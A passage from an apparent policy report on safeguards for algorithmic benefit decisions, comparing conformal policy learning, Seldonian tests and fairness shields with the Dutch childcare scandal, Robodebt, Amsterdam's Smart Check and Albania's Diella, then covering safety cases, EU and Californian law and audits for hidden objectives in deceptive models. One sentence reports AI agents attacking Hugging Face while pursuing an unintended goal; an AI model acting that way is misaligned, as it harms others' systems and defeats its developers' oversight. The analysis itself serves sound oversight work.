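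Simulations give clearer evidence because the researchers know whom the treatment harms. With a 10 percent limit on harm, conformal policy learning stayed close to the limit in simulated randomised experiments, while three other methods far exceeded it. The simulations deliberately used the least favourable relationship between outcomes with and without treatment. One of the other methods assumes this relationship doesn't occur, and another was not designed to limit harm.

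### Keeping two groups' approval rates close

Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, protect groups instead of individuals. Like a safety shield, a fairness shield watches a black-box policy and overrules some of its decisions. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, puts both kinds of shield into one formal framework. For a period of T decisions, the simplest guarantee is

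|share of group A's claims approved − share of group B's claims approved| ≤ κ

This must hold at the end of every possible sequence of T decisions, not just on average.

For each claim, the shield receives the claimant's group, the policy's recommendation and the penalty for overruling it. The algorithm that builds the shield works backwards from the end of the period. It gives a final tally a penalty of zero if the gap is within κ and an infinite penalty if it isn't. At each earlier point, it chooses to follow or overrule the recommendation, whichever has the lower expected penalty. It needs only the numbers of claims and approvals in each group, not the whole history, so building a shield for 100 decisions takes about a second. If the algorithm's probabilities for future claims and recommendations are wrong, the shield may overrule more decisions than necessary, but the limit still holds.

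Suppose κ is 10 percentage points and one of 100 claims remains. The policy has approved 30 of 50 claims from group A and 24 of 49 from group B, a gap of 11 points. Whatever the merits of the last claim, the shield must approve it if it comes from group B, which brings the gap to exactly 10 points, and refuse it if it comes from group A, which brings the gap to 9.8.

Even an unbiased policy can end up in this position. If a coin toss decided 50 claims from each group, the approval rates would differ by more than 10 points 27 percent of the time. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises comparing a single figure with a fixed threshold because it produces false alarms in small groups. Cano and colleagues accept this drawback because regulators often check fairness over a fixed period such as a quarter or a year.

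They tested the shields on four datasets, including one on reoffending and one on credit in Germany. Without a shield, the gap in approval rates exceeded the limit in 44 percent of cases. The gap for equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people who deserve approval, exceeded it in 65 percent. With a shield, neither gap ever exceeded the limit. At a limit of 10 points, enforcing equal approval rates reduced accuracy by less than 9 percent on every dataset. The loss from enforcing equal opportunity ranged from under 2 percent on the bank marketing data to over 50 percent on the German credit data, which would make the decisions nearly useless.

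Restarting the same shield every year doesn't guarantee fairness over several years. Suppose 10 people from group A and 90 from group B claim in a bad year, and the policy approves 10 percent of each group. In a good year, 90 from A and 10 from B claim, and it approves 90 percent of each. The two groups have equal approval rates within each year, but over both years the policy has approved 82 percent of A's claims and 18 percent of B's. Cano and colleagues also build shields that take past decisions into account. These shields stayed within the limit in every test over ten periods. However, their guarantee requires enough people from both groups, a condition that held in only about half of the runs for equal opportunity.

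A fairness shield also does not require the policy to approve any particular number of claims. If the policy refuses everyone, both groups have an approval rate of zero and the shield never intervenes.

### What breaks each guarantee

| Method | What it limits | How firmly | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seldonian algorithm | Average harm, as the user defines it | It releases an unacceptable rule with probability at most δ | Records that show the harm |
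| Conformal policy learning | The chance that treatment leaves a new person worse off | At most h, averaged over possible trials | A randomised trial, or good estimates from existing records |
| Fairness shield | The gap between two groups | In every sequence of T decisions | Each person's group and, for equal opportunity, the right answer in each case |

**Changing populations.** The first two methods assume that new cases come from the same population as the old ones. Say the town's rule wrongly refuses 30 percent of claims from self-employed people and 2.9 percent of the rest. If 2 percent of claimants are self-employed, the overall rate is 3.4 percent and the rule passes the test. If a factory closes and the self-employed share rises to 20 percent, the rate becomes 8.3 percent. A council that knows the new mix can correct for it by giving more weight to test cases from the self-employed,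 and Jin and Egami describe such a correction for their method. But reweighting doesn't help if people with the same characteristics start to respond differently. Over a single period, a fairness shield is less vulnerable to population changes because it counts the actual decisions.

**Unobserved outcomes.** If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have fled. If caseworkers check only the claims they approve, the records contain no wrong refusals, and a Seldonian test will pass a rule that wrongly refuses many claims. The town could fix this by fully investigating a random sample of refused claims. Conformal policy learning assumes the worst about unobserved outcomes, but it still needs data on the outcome that did occur. A requirement of equal approval rates is easy to enforce because it needs no outcome data, but it does not measure whether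 the decisions were right.

**Effects on other people.** Conformal policy learning assumes that one person's treatment can't affect another person's outcome. Suppose the town has 1,000 jobseekers and 100 vacancies, and a trial trains 50 of the jobseekers. Employers prefer trained applicants, so 20 of the 50 get jobs and the other 950 people get the remaining 80. The trial shows success rates of 40 percent with the course and 8 percent without it. But if the town trains everyone, there are still only 100 jobs, so the success rate is 10 percent, the same as with no course. During the trial, the 50 trained people took about 15 jobs that others would have had, and conformal policy learning doesn't count the people who missed out on those jobs as victims.

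A Seldonian algorithm that measured harm only among people who took the course would also miss harm to everyone else. A fairness shield could equalise access to the course without changing how many people lose out. Ferrara similarly criticises fairness research in general for mostly treating people as isolated cases. One of Ferrara's examples is a route-planning system that improves traffic overall but takes passing customers away from shops in certain neighbourhoods.

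### Decisions that reach everyone

A benefit rate applies to every resident of the town at once, so there is no untreated group to compare with. Comparing this year's residents with last year's mixes the effect of the rate with the effects of everything else that changed. A fairness shield has nothing to correct, even if the rate seriously harms both groups, because both get the same rate.

The council could treat each year as one case, but it would have far too few cases and they wouldn't be independent, as with ordinary testing. With n past cases, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 5 percent limit requires at least 19 cases before the method can approve anything. The Seldonian test with Hoeffding's inequality would need 600 years without a failure.

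The methods can still help with decisions the council makes under a given rate, such as which claims to approve or whom to offer training.

A national government could instead set different rates at random in 1,000 towns and treat each town as one case. This would reveal far more than one town's records, including effects on local rents and wages. But people might move to the more generous towns, so the towns wouldn't be independent, and the government would still have to wait decades for the slowest effects. If it then introduced the high rate everywhere, national taxes and prices would change too, and a trial of that rate in only some towns could not show these changes. The town that trained 50 jobseekers and then all 1,000 had the same problem on a smaller scale.

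## Comparing the safeguards with known failures of public algorithms

Governments have used algorithms in decisions about benefits, and some failed badly enough to prompt official inquiries. We can use the records to ask which safeguard would have caught each fault. Systems in the Netherlands and Australia ran for years and harmed many people. Amsterdam dropped a system after a short pilot, and Albania has announced one but hasn't built it yet.

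### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state helps about 583,000 households pay for childcare, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the country's data protection authority. From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits office ran a risk classification model every month on new and changed applications for childcare and rent benefits. The model combined many indicators into a score, and staff manually checked the applications with the highest scores. New applicants got no money until the check was over.

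The model selected cases, but staff always decided who was entitled to a benefit. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that staff saw only a citizen number and didn't know why the model had selected the case.

The worst harm came from how staff then treated families. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), a junior finance minister, told parliament in a letter that the office applied the law very strictly until the end of 2019. Staff could stop a family's childcare benefit and reclaim it because some information was missing or because the parents hadn't paid a small part of their own contribution.

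In *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits office reported what happened to the people the model selected. The model picked almost 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of cases. Of the more than 80,000 people involved, the agency that compensates victims of the scandal has recognised about 5,500.

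The model's faults came to light slowly. In July 2020 the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and the office shut the model down for good that month. The authority later fined the finance minister €2.75 million, partly for this use of nationality. In April 2022 the government reported that a second indicator, the age of a person's citizen number, was also linked to nationality. According to the model's data protection assessment, this indicator was meant to show how long someone had been in the Netherlands. Parliament had received the assessment five months before the April report, but the government had not drawn attention to the indicator's purpose in its letters. The people selected were disproportionately single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

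To find out whether selection by the model led to harsher treatment, the office compared 1,200 cases selected by the model with 1,200 selected in other ways. For childcare benefit, the other cases were mostly families who received large amounts. Excluding files chosen because the applicant was a recognised victim, 146 of the model's 500 childcare applicants were recognised victims, compared with 145 of the other 500. The study found no sign that staff treated the model's cases more harshly. However, the office's own staff read the files, although two outside professors checked the method and results. Nobody judged whether the decisions had been right, and the comparison group for rent benefit proved unsuitable. Despite these limits, the study suggests that the model selected who would face a harsh rule and that the rule itself caused most of the harm.

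A fairness shield, which overrules some decisions so that two groups' rates stay close, could have made the office check Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. It would have spread the harsh treatment more evenly between the two groups but would not have made it milder.

A Seldonian test, which approves a rule only if past records show that it does little harm, might have approved the whole system. The 93,000 selected applications led to 3,700 formal objections, or 4.0 percent. If the office had counted each objection as a mistake, the upper bound on the error rate would have been 4.4 percent, which is below a limit of 5 percent. But objections are a poor measure of the harm, because a family that lost its benefit over a small unpaid sum and didn't object would count as a correct decision. A limit on the share of people harmed would not have been much stricter, since a 5 percent limit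 would have allowed harm to about 29,000 of the 583,000 households.

A much simpler shield, one that blocked the office from stopping a benefit before the deadline for missing information, would have caught one of the faults. It would need only a few dates from the file and no model of society. The law required the office to ask for missing information, send a reminder if the answer was incomplete, and wait for the deadline before stopping a benefit. In the sample of childcare cases from the model, 221 people sent no answer or an incomplete one, and the office sent a reminder to only 71 of them. In the comparison group, it sent a reminder to 14 out of 197. Some departments stopped the benefit at the same time as they sent the reminder. However, the shield would still have let the office reclaim a whole benefit over a small debt, as long as the reminder had gone out on time.

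### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services designed Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits going back to 2010–11, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) explains. The scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which takes a person's yearly income from tax records and assumes that they earned the same amount in every two-week period:

income per fortnight = yearly income / 26

Suppose a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $300 a fortnight. A student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing, then stops working and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The student's yearly income is $26,000, so averaging it over 26 fortnights gives $1,000 for each one, including those without work. By this calculation, each payment was $350 too high and the student owes $4,550, when in fact the student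 owes nothing.

The formula works for people with a steady income. An expert witness wrote in The Conversation that it was unlikely to be accurate for many people without standard full-time hours, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

Estimates of the damage differ because they count different things. Mortgage Business reports that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Community Legal Centres Australia, a network of free legal services, reports in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic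 injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

Tribunals and critics could identify the fault in the Robodebt scheme without opening a black box. Numerous tribunal decisions struck down its use of averaging while it was running, and public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report on the scheme. The government still continued the scheme until November 2019, and the Federal Court ruled it unlawful that year. In 2020 the government agreed to an A$1.2 billion settlement and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

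In its July 2023 report, the royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also heard evidence that officials had ignored advice about whether the scheme was lawful. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports that a sealed chapter referred several people for civil or criminal action, though a referral is not a finding of guilt.

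Robodebt resembles the town's by-law more than its neural network, because anyone can read a formula that divides income by 26. Critics would have learned nothing new from the published code. The debts would still have been unlawful if formal verification had proved that the program divided correctly for every possible income.

An ordinary test on a random sample would probably have exposed the problem. If one debt in ten was wrong, a sample of 300 would contain about 30 wrong debts. But someone would have had to collect payslips for the fortnights each debt covered. The scheme claimed debts from averages without that evidence, so its records couldn't show the error. A wrong debt that someone paid without protest looked the same as a correct one.

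Berdoz and Wattenhofer's filter, which blocks actions that could push a society's future welfare below a floor, would have missed Robodebt if welfare were a plain average, because the average can stay well above the floor while hundreds of thousands of people are treated terribly. Australia had about 24 million people in 2016, so Robodebt's 400,000 victims were 1.7 percent of the population. Even if the debts permanently lowered each victim's satisfaction by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the national average would fall by only 0.005. On the 0-to-10 welfare scale used in the town example, that is 0.05, a fifth of the filter's 0.25 allowance for error.

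A gatekeeper with a narrower rule could have stopped the scheme. Blocking every debt notice that lacked evidence of income for the fortnight concerned would have blocked every averaged debt. But the department, which accepted averages as evidence, would probably have written the rule.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid this kind of scandal. Its Smart Check model predicted which welfare applications deserved investigation. By using it, the city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more invalid applications and treat groups fairly. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as income, assets and housing, but not gender or ethnicity. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model designed to show people how each input affects the score. The city assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights, and Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes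 how a citizen council advised on the model's design and use.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an investigation by a group of journalists, used the city's code, documents and aggregate results. It gives these figures for an early version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
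| Share of those flagged who didn't need investigation | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people who didn't need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was biased against Dutch applicants by the second measure and against non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The third figure is the product of the first two, so the three can't be changed independently. For example, the model could lower the third figure for non-Dutch applicants to the Dutch level of 13.7 percent by flagging 41 percent of them instead of 53 percent, if it were still wrong about a third of those it flagged.

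The city chose the third measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. Investigators could ask for bank statements, call people in for meetings and visit their homes. The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts check the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

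The developers then retrained the model, giving more weight to Western applicants who deserved investigation and non-Western applicants who didn't. This almost eliminated the difference between Western and non-Western applicants, and the city began using the model on real applications.

In the pilot, women were 22 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones, which reversed the original bias. The number of investigations mostly rose, but investigations were about as likely to be justified as when caseworkers chose the cases. In late November 2023, the city announced that it was shelving the project. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city had found that the system was still not fair and effective.

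Lighthouse Reports says the Smart Check pilot ran from June to August 2023, while *Researchworthiness*, the model's official entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, gives the dates as April to July. The register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry still describes it as fairer and more effective than staff, a claim the pilot didn't confirm.

Some of the new bias may have been due to chance. If a pilot included 500 men and 500 women and the model wrongly flagged about a tenth of them, a gap of 22 percent would appear more than a quarter of the time even if the model treated both groups alike. The city also could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results when it reran the analysis for the journalists. The rise in investigations more likely came from the training data, in which more than half of the cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had normally flagged about 7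 percent of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that this made the cut-off score too low. The city could have corrected this by raising the cut-off, but a low cut-off would not explain why the bias changed direction.

A Seldonian test on the earlier applications might well have approved the reweighted model, which looked fair on them. A fairness shield would have operated on the live cases, but it couldn't have enforced the city's chosen measure in real time, because nobody knows a flag is wrong until someone has investigated. The shield could have equalised the share of people flagged in each group, but only for the groups the city named. The city had tried to correct only for bias by nationality, and the gap in wrongful flags between full-time parents and other people grew as a result.

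The safeguard that worked was a limited trial on live cases, with results broken down by group and caseworkers who could take over again. The trial resembled a Seldonian algorithm that returns "No Solution Found", though it had no formal bound. Some applicants still faced unnecessary investigations during the pilot, but the city ended it after months rather than years.

### Albania's AI minister

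On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a cabinet member. Reuters (2025) reported that it would manage and award all public tenders in which the government hires private companies. Rama promised "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption" (Semafor, *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement*, 2025).

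Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. The presidential decree that approved the cabinet four days after the announcement didn't list it as a minister. According to DW, the decree instead made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, which has no legal existence. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, reported in February that Diella was still technically a chatbot, and an IT expert found no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. There is therefore no record of its decisions harming or protecting anyone.

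The agency that developed Diella is under criminal investigation. In December 2025 an anti-corruption court placed its director and deputy director under house arrest. The Tirana Times reported that prosecutors suspect both of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's tenders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), citing an investigation by a network of reporters, reports that authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Both officials and two company owners faced charges, but by August 2026 none had been indicted. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reports that in October the former director was still under investigation and had to report to the authorities. These are allegations, and the contract to develop Diella isn't among the suspect tenders.

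The allegations suggest where a safeguard on Diella's decisions would fall short. Prosecutors suspect that officials wrote tender requirements to favour particular companies. If a town asks for a certificate that only one local firm holds, an AI system that applies the requirements perfectly will choose that firm, and a gatekeeper that checks the award against them will approve it. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped and threatened a businessman in 2025 to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. Even an evaluator that can't be corrupted wouldn't protect companies from such threats, because they happen outside the system.

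A promise of zero corruption is also hard to turn into a specification. The government can count contracts with only one bidder, which Rama said made up 23 percent of contracts in Albania in 2025, compared with 32.3 percent in the European Union. But colluding companies can submit two bids, so this share could fall without any reduction in corruption.

The government's plans have become less radical, though not steadily. On 10 November 2026, 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* quoted Rama in its headline as aiming to do procurement entirely with AI. Later that month, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, an official account of the new procurement system, reported Rama's assurance that technology would support every step but humans would still make the decisions. Rama said the government was only now ready to start building the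 system. Diella is supposed to assemble a file on each company from more than 40 public registers and to oversee technical requirements, price limits and the evaluation of bids.

An official who signs whatever Diella ranks first would satisfy that assurance. The Dutch benefits office also left every decision to staff, who still took benefits away from families under an unreasonably strict rule. Human decisions are a safeguard only if the people making them have enough information, time and authority to disagree with the system.

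### Where the faults lay

The three systems that affected real cases had faults in different places:

| System | Fault in the law or objective | Fault in the model | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch risk model | Staff could reclaim a benefit over a small gap or debt | It used nationality and a stand-in for it | 6 years and 7 months |
| Robodebt | It treated an average as proof of a debt | None beyond the rule itself | About 4 years and 4 months |
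| Smart Check | The city corrected for only one kind of bias | Wrongful flags shifted between groups, and investigations rose | About 3 months |

The two most harmful systems both had a fault in the law or in how officials applied it. Two of the three also had a fault in the model. None of the known faults came from a hidden objective in Berdoz and Wattenhofer's sense, and Diella hasn't made any decisions that could reveal one.

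That is only weak evidence about more capable AI. A formula that divides income by 26 can't have a hidden objective, and a model that adds up 15 factors can hardly have one. Known failures are also a biased sample, because they exclude any hidden objective that was never discovered. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face are better evidence of what a capable system might do when it pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. The public cases show that a government can cause enormous harm with a system whose purpose is written down.

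The best argument for verifiable safeguards is that much of this conduct broke existing rules. Dutch law required the office to send a reminder before stopping a benefit, and data protection law barred the model from using nationality as it did. Australian law didn't allow debts based on averages alone. Applying these rules didn't require a social welfare function or a forecast of society. Tribunals and critics pointed out the problem with Robodebt for about three years without stopping it. A gatekeeper between the program and the debt notices could have blocked the first notice, whether or not officials took the legal advice seriously.

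However, the department that runs the system would probably write the gatekeeper's rule. The Dutch office could have specified that staff must stop every benefit with missing information, and a perfect gatekeeper would have enforced this even when a caseworker wanted to make an exception. Robodebt's designers could have obtained a proof that every debt matched the averaging formula. A minister could then have cited the proof against critics, even though it would not have shown whether the debts were lawful.

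Departments can also use a system's output where the gatekeeper doesn't cover it. The Dutch government told parliament in December 2021 that certain fraud investigations had not used the model. Four months later it admitted that staff had added the model's risk scores to assessments that could lead to such investigations, and that other investigations had also used the scores. A review by the accounting firm PwC later found that this wider use hadn't directly caused corrections or stopped benefits, according to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*. But a safeguard that covered only benefit decisions wouldn't have detected the wider use.

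Smart Check is the hardest case for supporters of formal guarantees, because the city found the problem with a pilot and some arithmetic and was willing to stop. Australia's government also had plenty of evidence but carried on. In these cases, the most useful thing to verify seems to be a short procedural rule that protects each person, such as "no debt without evidence for the period concerned", rather than a floor under average welfare. Such a rule would do more good if a court or legislature wrote it and the department couldn't change it on its own. The Standard reported that the royal commission's 57 recommendations included a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, which would at least give the job of checking to someone outside the department.

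## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to deploy

Besides approving or rejecting an AI policy outright, a council could use the policy's recommendation as advice and vote on the benefit rate itself, or let the policy set the rate for one year. Waiting can also do harm. If the policy would raise average satisfaction from 0.60 to 0.62, satisfaction is 0.02 lower than it could have been in each year of delay.

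Suppose the policy also has a chance q of causing a collapse that leaves satisfaction at 0.30 permanently, while the council's present method carries no such risk. Using the policy for one year and then going back to the old method is exactly as good as never using it when

(1 − q) × (0.62 + 0.9 × 6) + q × 3 = 6

Here 6 is the town's score under the old method and 3 is its score after a collapse. The solution is q = 0.0066, or about one year in 150. To show with 95 percent confidence, by testing alone, that the risk is lower, the council would need about 450 independent years without a collapse. The old method presumably also has some risk. In that case only the extra risk matters, but that is even harder to measure.

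### A safety case for the town

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power present this kind of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is true or false, evidence is a set of facts such as test results, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

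Traditional safety cases depend on engineers knowing how each component will behave. Lee and colleagues explain that this doesn't work for AI, because developers discover what a model can do only after training it. There is also often no agreed right answer to test against, so developers may have to argue that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. And a vendor can update a model without its user having any control over the change. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend updating the safety case as new results come in and having a government body or accredited third party examine it.

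The council first has to decide what to claim. It could claim that if the policy sets the rate in 2027, the town will still have at least $20 million in reserve at the end of that year. With another $20 million of income, the reserve would cover the low rate in 2028 even if 100,000 people claimed it, twice the highest number on record. Claiming that the policy is "safe for the town" would be too broad, because nobody can predict residents' satisfaction well enough over decades.

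Suppose the town starts 2027 with $60 million and will receive at least $20 million, so it can spend $60 million on benefits. If at most 75,000 people claim, the low, middle and high rates cost at most $30, $60 and $105 million. The gatekeeper therefore allows the low and middle rates and replaces the high rate with the low one.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The low and middle rates cost at most $60 million if at most 75,000 people claim | Arithmetic | Proved |
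| The gatekeeper's program never lets the high rate through | A check of the code for all three rates | Proved |
| The town has $60 million | An audit of its accounts | Measured |
| No rate reaches the payment system except through the gatekeeper | Inspection, and attempts to get around it | Measured, for the routes that testers tried |
| At most 75,000 people claim | Records with never more than 50,000 claimants | Assumed |
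| Income is at least $20 million | Past tax receipts | Assumed |

The council might estimate a 0.5 percent chance of an error in the accounts, a 1 percent chance that there is a way around the gatekeeper, a 3 percent chance of too many claimants and a 0.5 percent chance of too little income. The chance of at least one of these problems is at most their sum, 5 percent, even if the problems are related. These figures are judgments, but they show where more work would help. A better estimate of the number of claimants could reduce the total by more than half, but a more rigorous proof would not reduce it at all.

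The case doesn't establish that residents will be satisfied, and the council should write that down. It might still approve the policy for a year because past councils have often set each of the two permitted rates. But if the town spends a year on the low rate when it could afford the middle one, someone like Ann might be evicted.

### What the law requires as of December 2026

If the town were in the European Union, it would have to consider the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. An annex to the Act lists high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

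The duties for these systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date. A public authority whose system is already in use by then has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless a significant change in the system's design brings the duties forward. A town that adopted its policy in January 2027 and set a rate every January could set four rates before it had to comply, although retraining the network every spring might count as a significant change.

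It isn't clear that the town's policy would be high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that evaluating eligibility includes evaluating the level of benefit a person receives, and lowering the rate does reduce people's benefits. But the examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* concern individual applicants, such as a system that recommends whether someone should get unemployment benefit and how much, and none of them sets one rate for everybody. The draft also excludes tax remission from this category because it isn't a benefit or service as such, and a system that sets tax rates seems even further outside it. If the category covers only decisions about individual applicants, an AI system that sets the income of 50,000 claimants would not be high-risk, even though one that flags a single application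 for a fraud check would be. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the final guidelines are due by August 2027.

A public body that uses a high-risk system will have to assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, the official text of this duty, the assessment must cover:

- how, for how long and how often the body will use the system
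- who is likely to be affected, and what harm they could suffer
- how people will oversee the system
- what the body will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The body must send the results to a national supervisor and update the assessment if the facts change. Gill-Pedro (2025) argues in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* that this is a minimum and that member states may demand stricter scrutiny before a public body deploys a system.

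Article 9 of the Act comes closest to a formal guarantee. It requires the provider to test a high-risk system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance, and to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. A statistical certificate such as CORE-RL's could meet the testing requirement. But the Act doesn't set the thresholds, and for benefits systems the provider checks its own compliance.

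Data protection law already limits automated decisions about individuals. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Having an official sign the output may not be enough to avoid the rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. An AI system that refused benefit claims by itself would therefore probably need a specific law behind it. The yearly rate is probably outside Article 22, because it isn't a decision about a particular person. (The Commission proposed new wording for the article in November 2025, so a council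 should check the version in force.)

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that develop the most capable AI models. These developers must publish reports on how they assess catastrophic risks and report critical incidents within 15 days, but they don't need an outside audit before release (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*). A town whose policy was built on such a model could read the developer's report, but would find little in it about benefits. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so bankrupting a town would not count.

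None of these laws requires a formal guarantee. A council could include a proof in its evidence, but it could also comply without one.

### The audit gap

Even when a law requires evidence of safety, outsiders may not be able to check that evidence. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, including voluntary codes in Canada and Australia and AI companies' own safety frameworks. For each one, they compared the model access needed for the required evidence with the access that independent evaluators routinely get. They call the difference the audit gap. At the lowest level of access, an evaluator sees only the model's outputs. Higher levels add documents, then the model's internal activity, then its full weights and training data.

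They rated three of the 21 red, meaning verification would need access that independent evaluators don't have. The three were the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, SB 53 and an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. Sixteen were amber, meaning evaluators could partly verify the claims with special access. Singapore's testing framework was partly green, and a United Nations resolution got no rating.

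The gap is widest for claims that something, such as a hidden objective, is absent, because tests that find nothing can't rule it out, as Santos-Grueiro also proved. For moderate risks that can be broken into measurable parts, such as bias between groups, Seth and Sankarapu concede that behavioural evidence is often adequate. They consider Singapore's AI Verify the best example because its claims mostly stay within what its tests can show. The town's daily sample of 300 benefit claims is adequate for the same reason.

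The ratings are less convincing than this argument. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the primary legal text, and these did not include the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which matter most to a council. They did check SB 53, but the paper still says it has no civil penalties, although the Act allows up to $1 million per violation. The gap also depends on a law's assumptions, which are partly a matter of interpretation. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks. Seth and Sankarapu infer that these descriptions are meaningful only if developers can establish properties such as the absence of hidden objectives, but a legislator could reply that the law requires only disclosure. They acknowledge that a developer can comply with the law while the gap remains, and that their ratings are partly normative.

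They propose that laws state what behavioural tests can and cannot establish, and set different standards for claims of absence. They also want the evaluators who already test models by agreement with developers to examine internal evidence. In their pilot, a developer would support a claim such as "the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons" in three ways:

- A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, must score a random positive case above a random negative one at least 95 percent of the time.
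- Disabling particular components must make the model refuse measurably less often.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training must show that the relevant internal structure appeared during that training.

An outside evaluator would reproduce the results on secure hardware that keeps the model secret, and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed.

The pilot might produce useful evidence, but it doesn't seem to cover the claims that worry Seth and Sankarapu most. Ordinary tests can already measure how often a model refuses. The pilot accepts only claims that an evaluator can decide on a set of test cases, which excludes "this policy has no hidden objective." Seth and Sankarapu also say that secure hardware can't yet handle the largest models without prohibitive cost. They cite AuditBench as a sign that internal audits are becoming practical, although tools that read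 internal activity did poorly on its hardest models.

Both authors work for Lexsi Labs, a company in this field that may gain if regulators start asking for internal evidence. To their credit, they say they would substantially revise their position if trials over the next two or three years show that internal evidence distinguishes well-behaved models from deceptive ones no better than good behavioural tests do.

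The town's safety case avoids most of this problem because it relies on the gatekeeper and makes no claim about the policy's objective. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such controls can limit risk as long as they work, but argue that some laws require evidence about the model itself.

### What has to continue after approval

The two assumptions in the safety case could fail at any time, so the council has to keep checking them. It should also record the model's forecasts before the results come in. Suppose the model gives an 80 percent range for the number of claimants in each month of 2027. If the ranges are right and the months are independent, six or more of the 12 counts will fall outside them only 2 percent of the time. In practice, one bad month tends to follow another, so six misses would justify a review but wouldn't prove the model wrong. Twelve good forecasts wouldn't prove it right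 either, because the year may not have included a shock such as a factory closure.

The council should write down in advance what would suspend the policy, because it is hard to agree on a limit after someone has passed it. For the town, the conditions could be:

- The number of claimants passes 65,000, which leaves some time before it reaches 75,000.
- The largest employer announces that it will close, or something else happens that the model can't represent.
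- The vendor changes the network or the gatekeeper.
- Auditors find a payment that didn't go through the gatekeeper.

Someone then has to set the rate. If the AI system has done this for ten years, the town may no longer have anyone who knows how. To prevent this, staff could write their own recommendation every year before they see the policy's. This keeps them in practice and gives the council something to compare the policy with.

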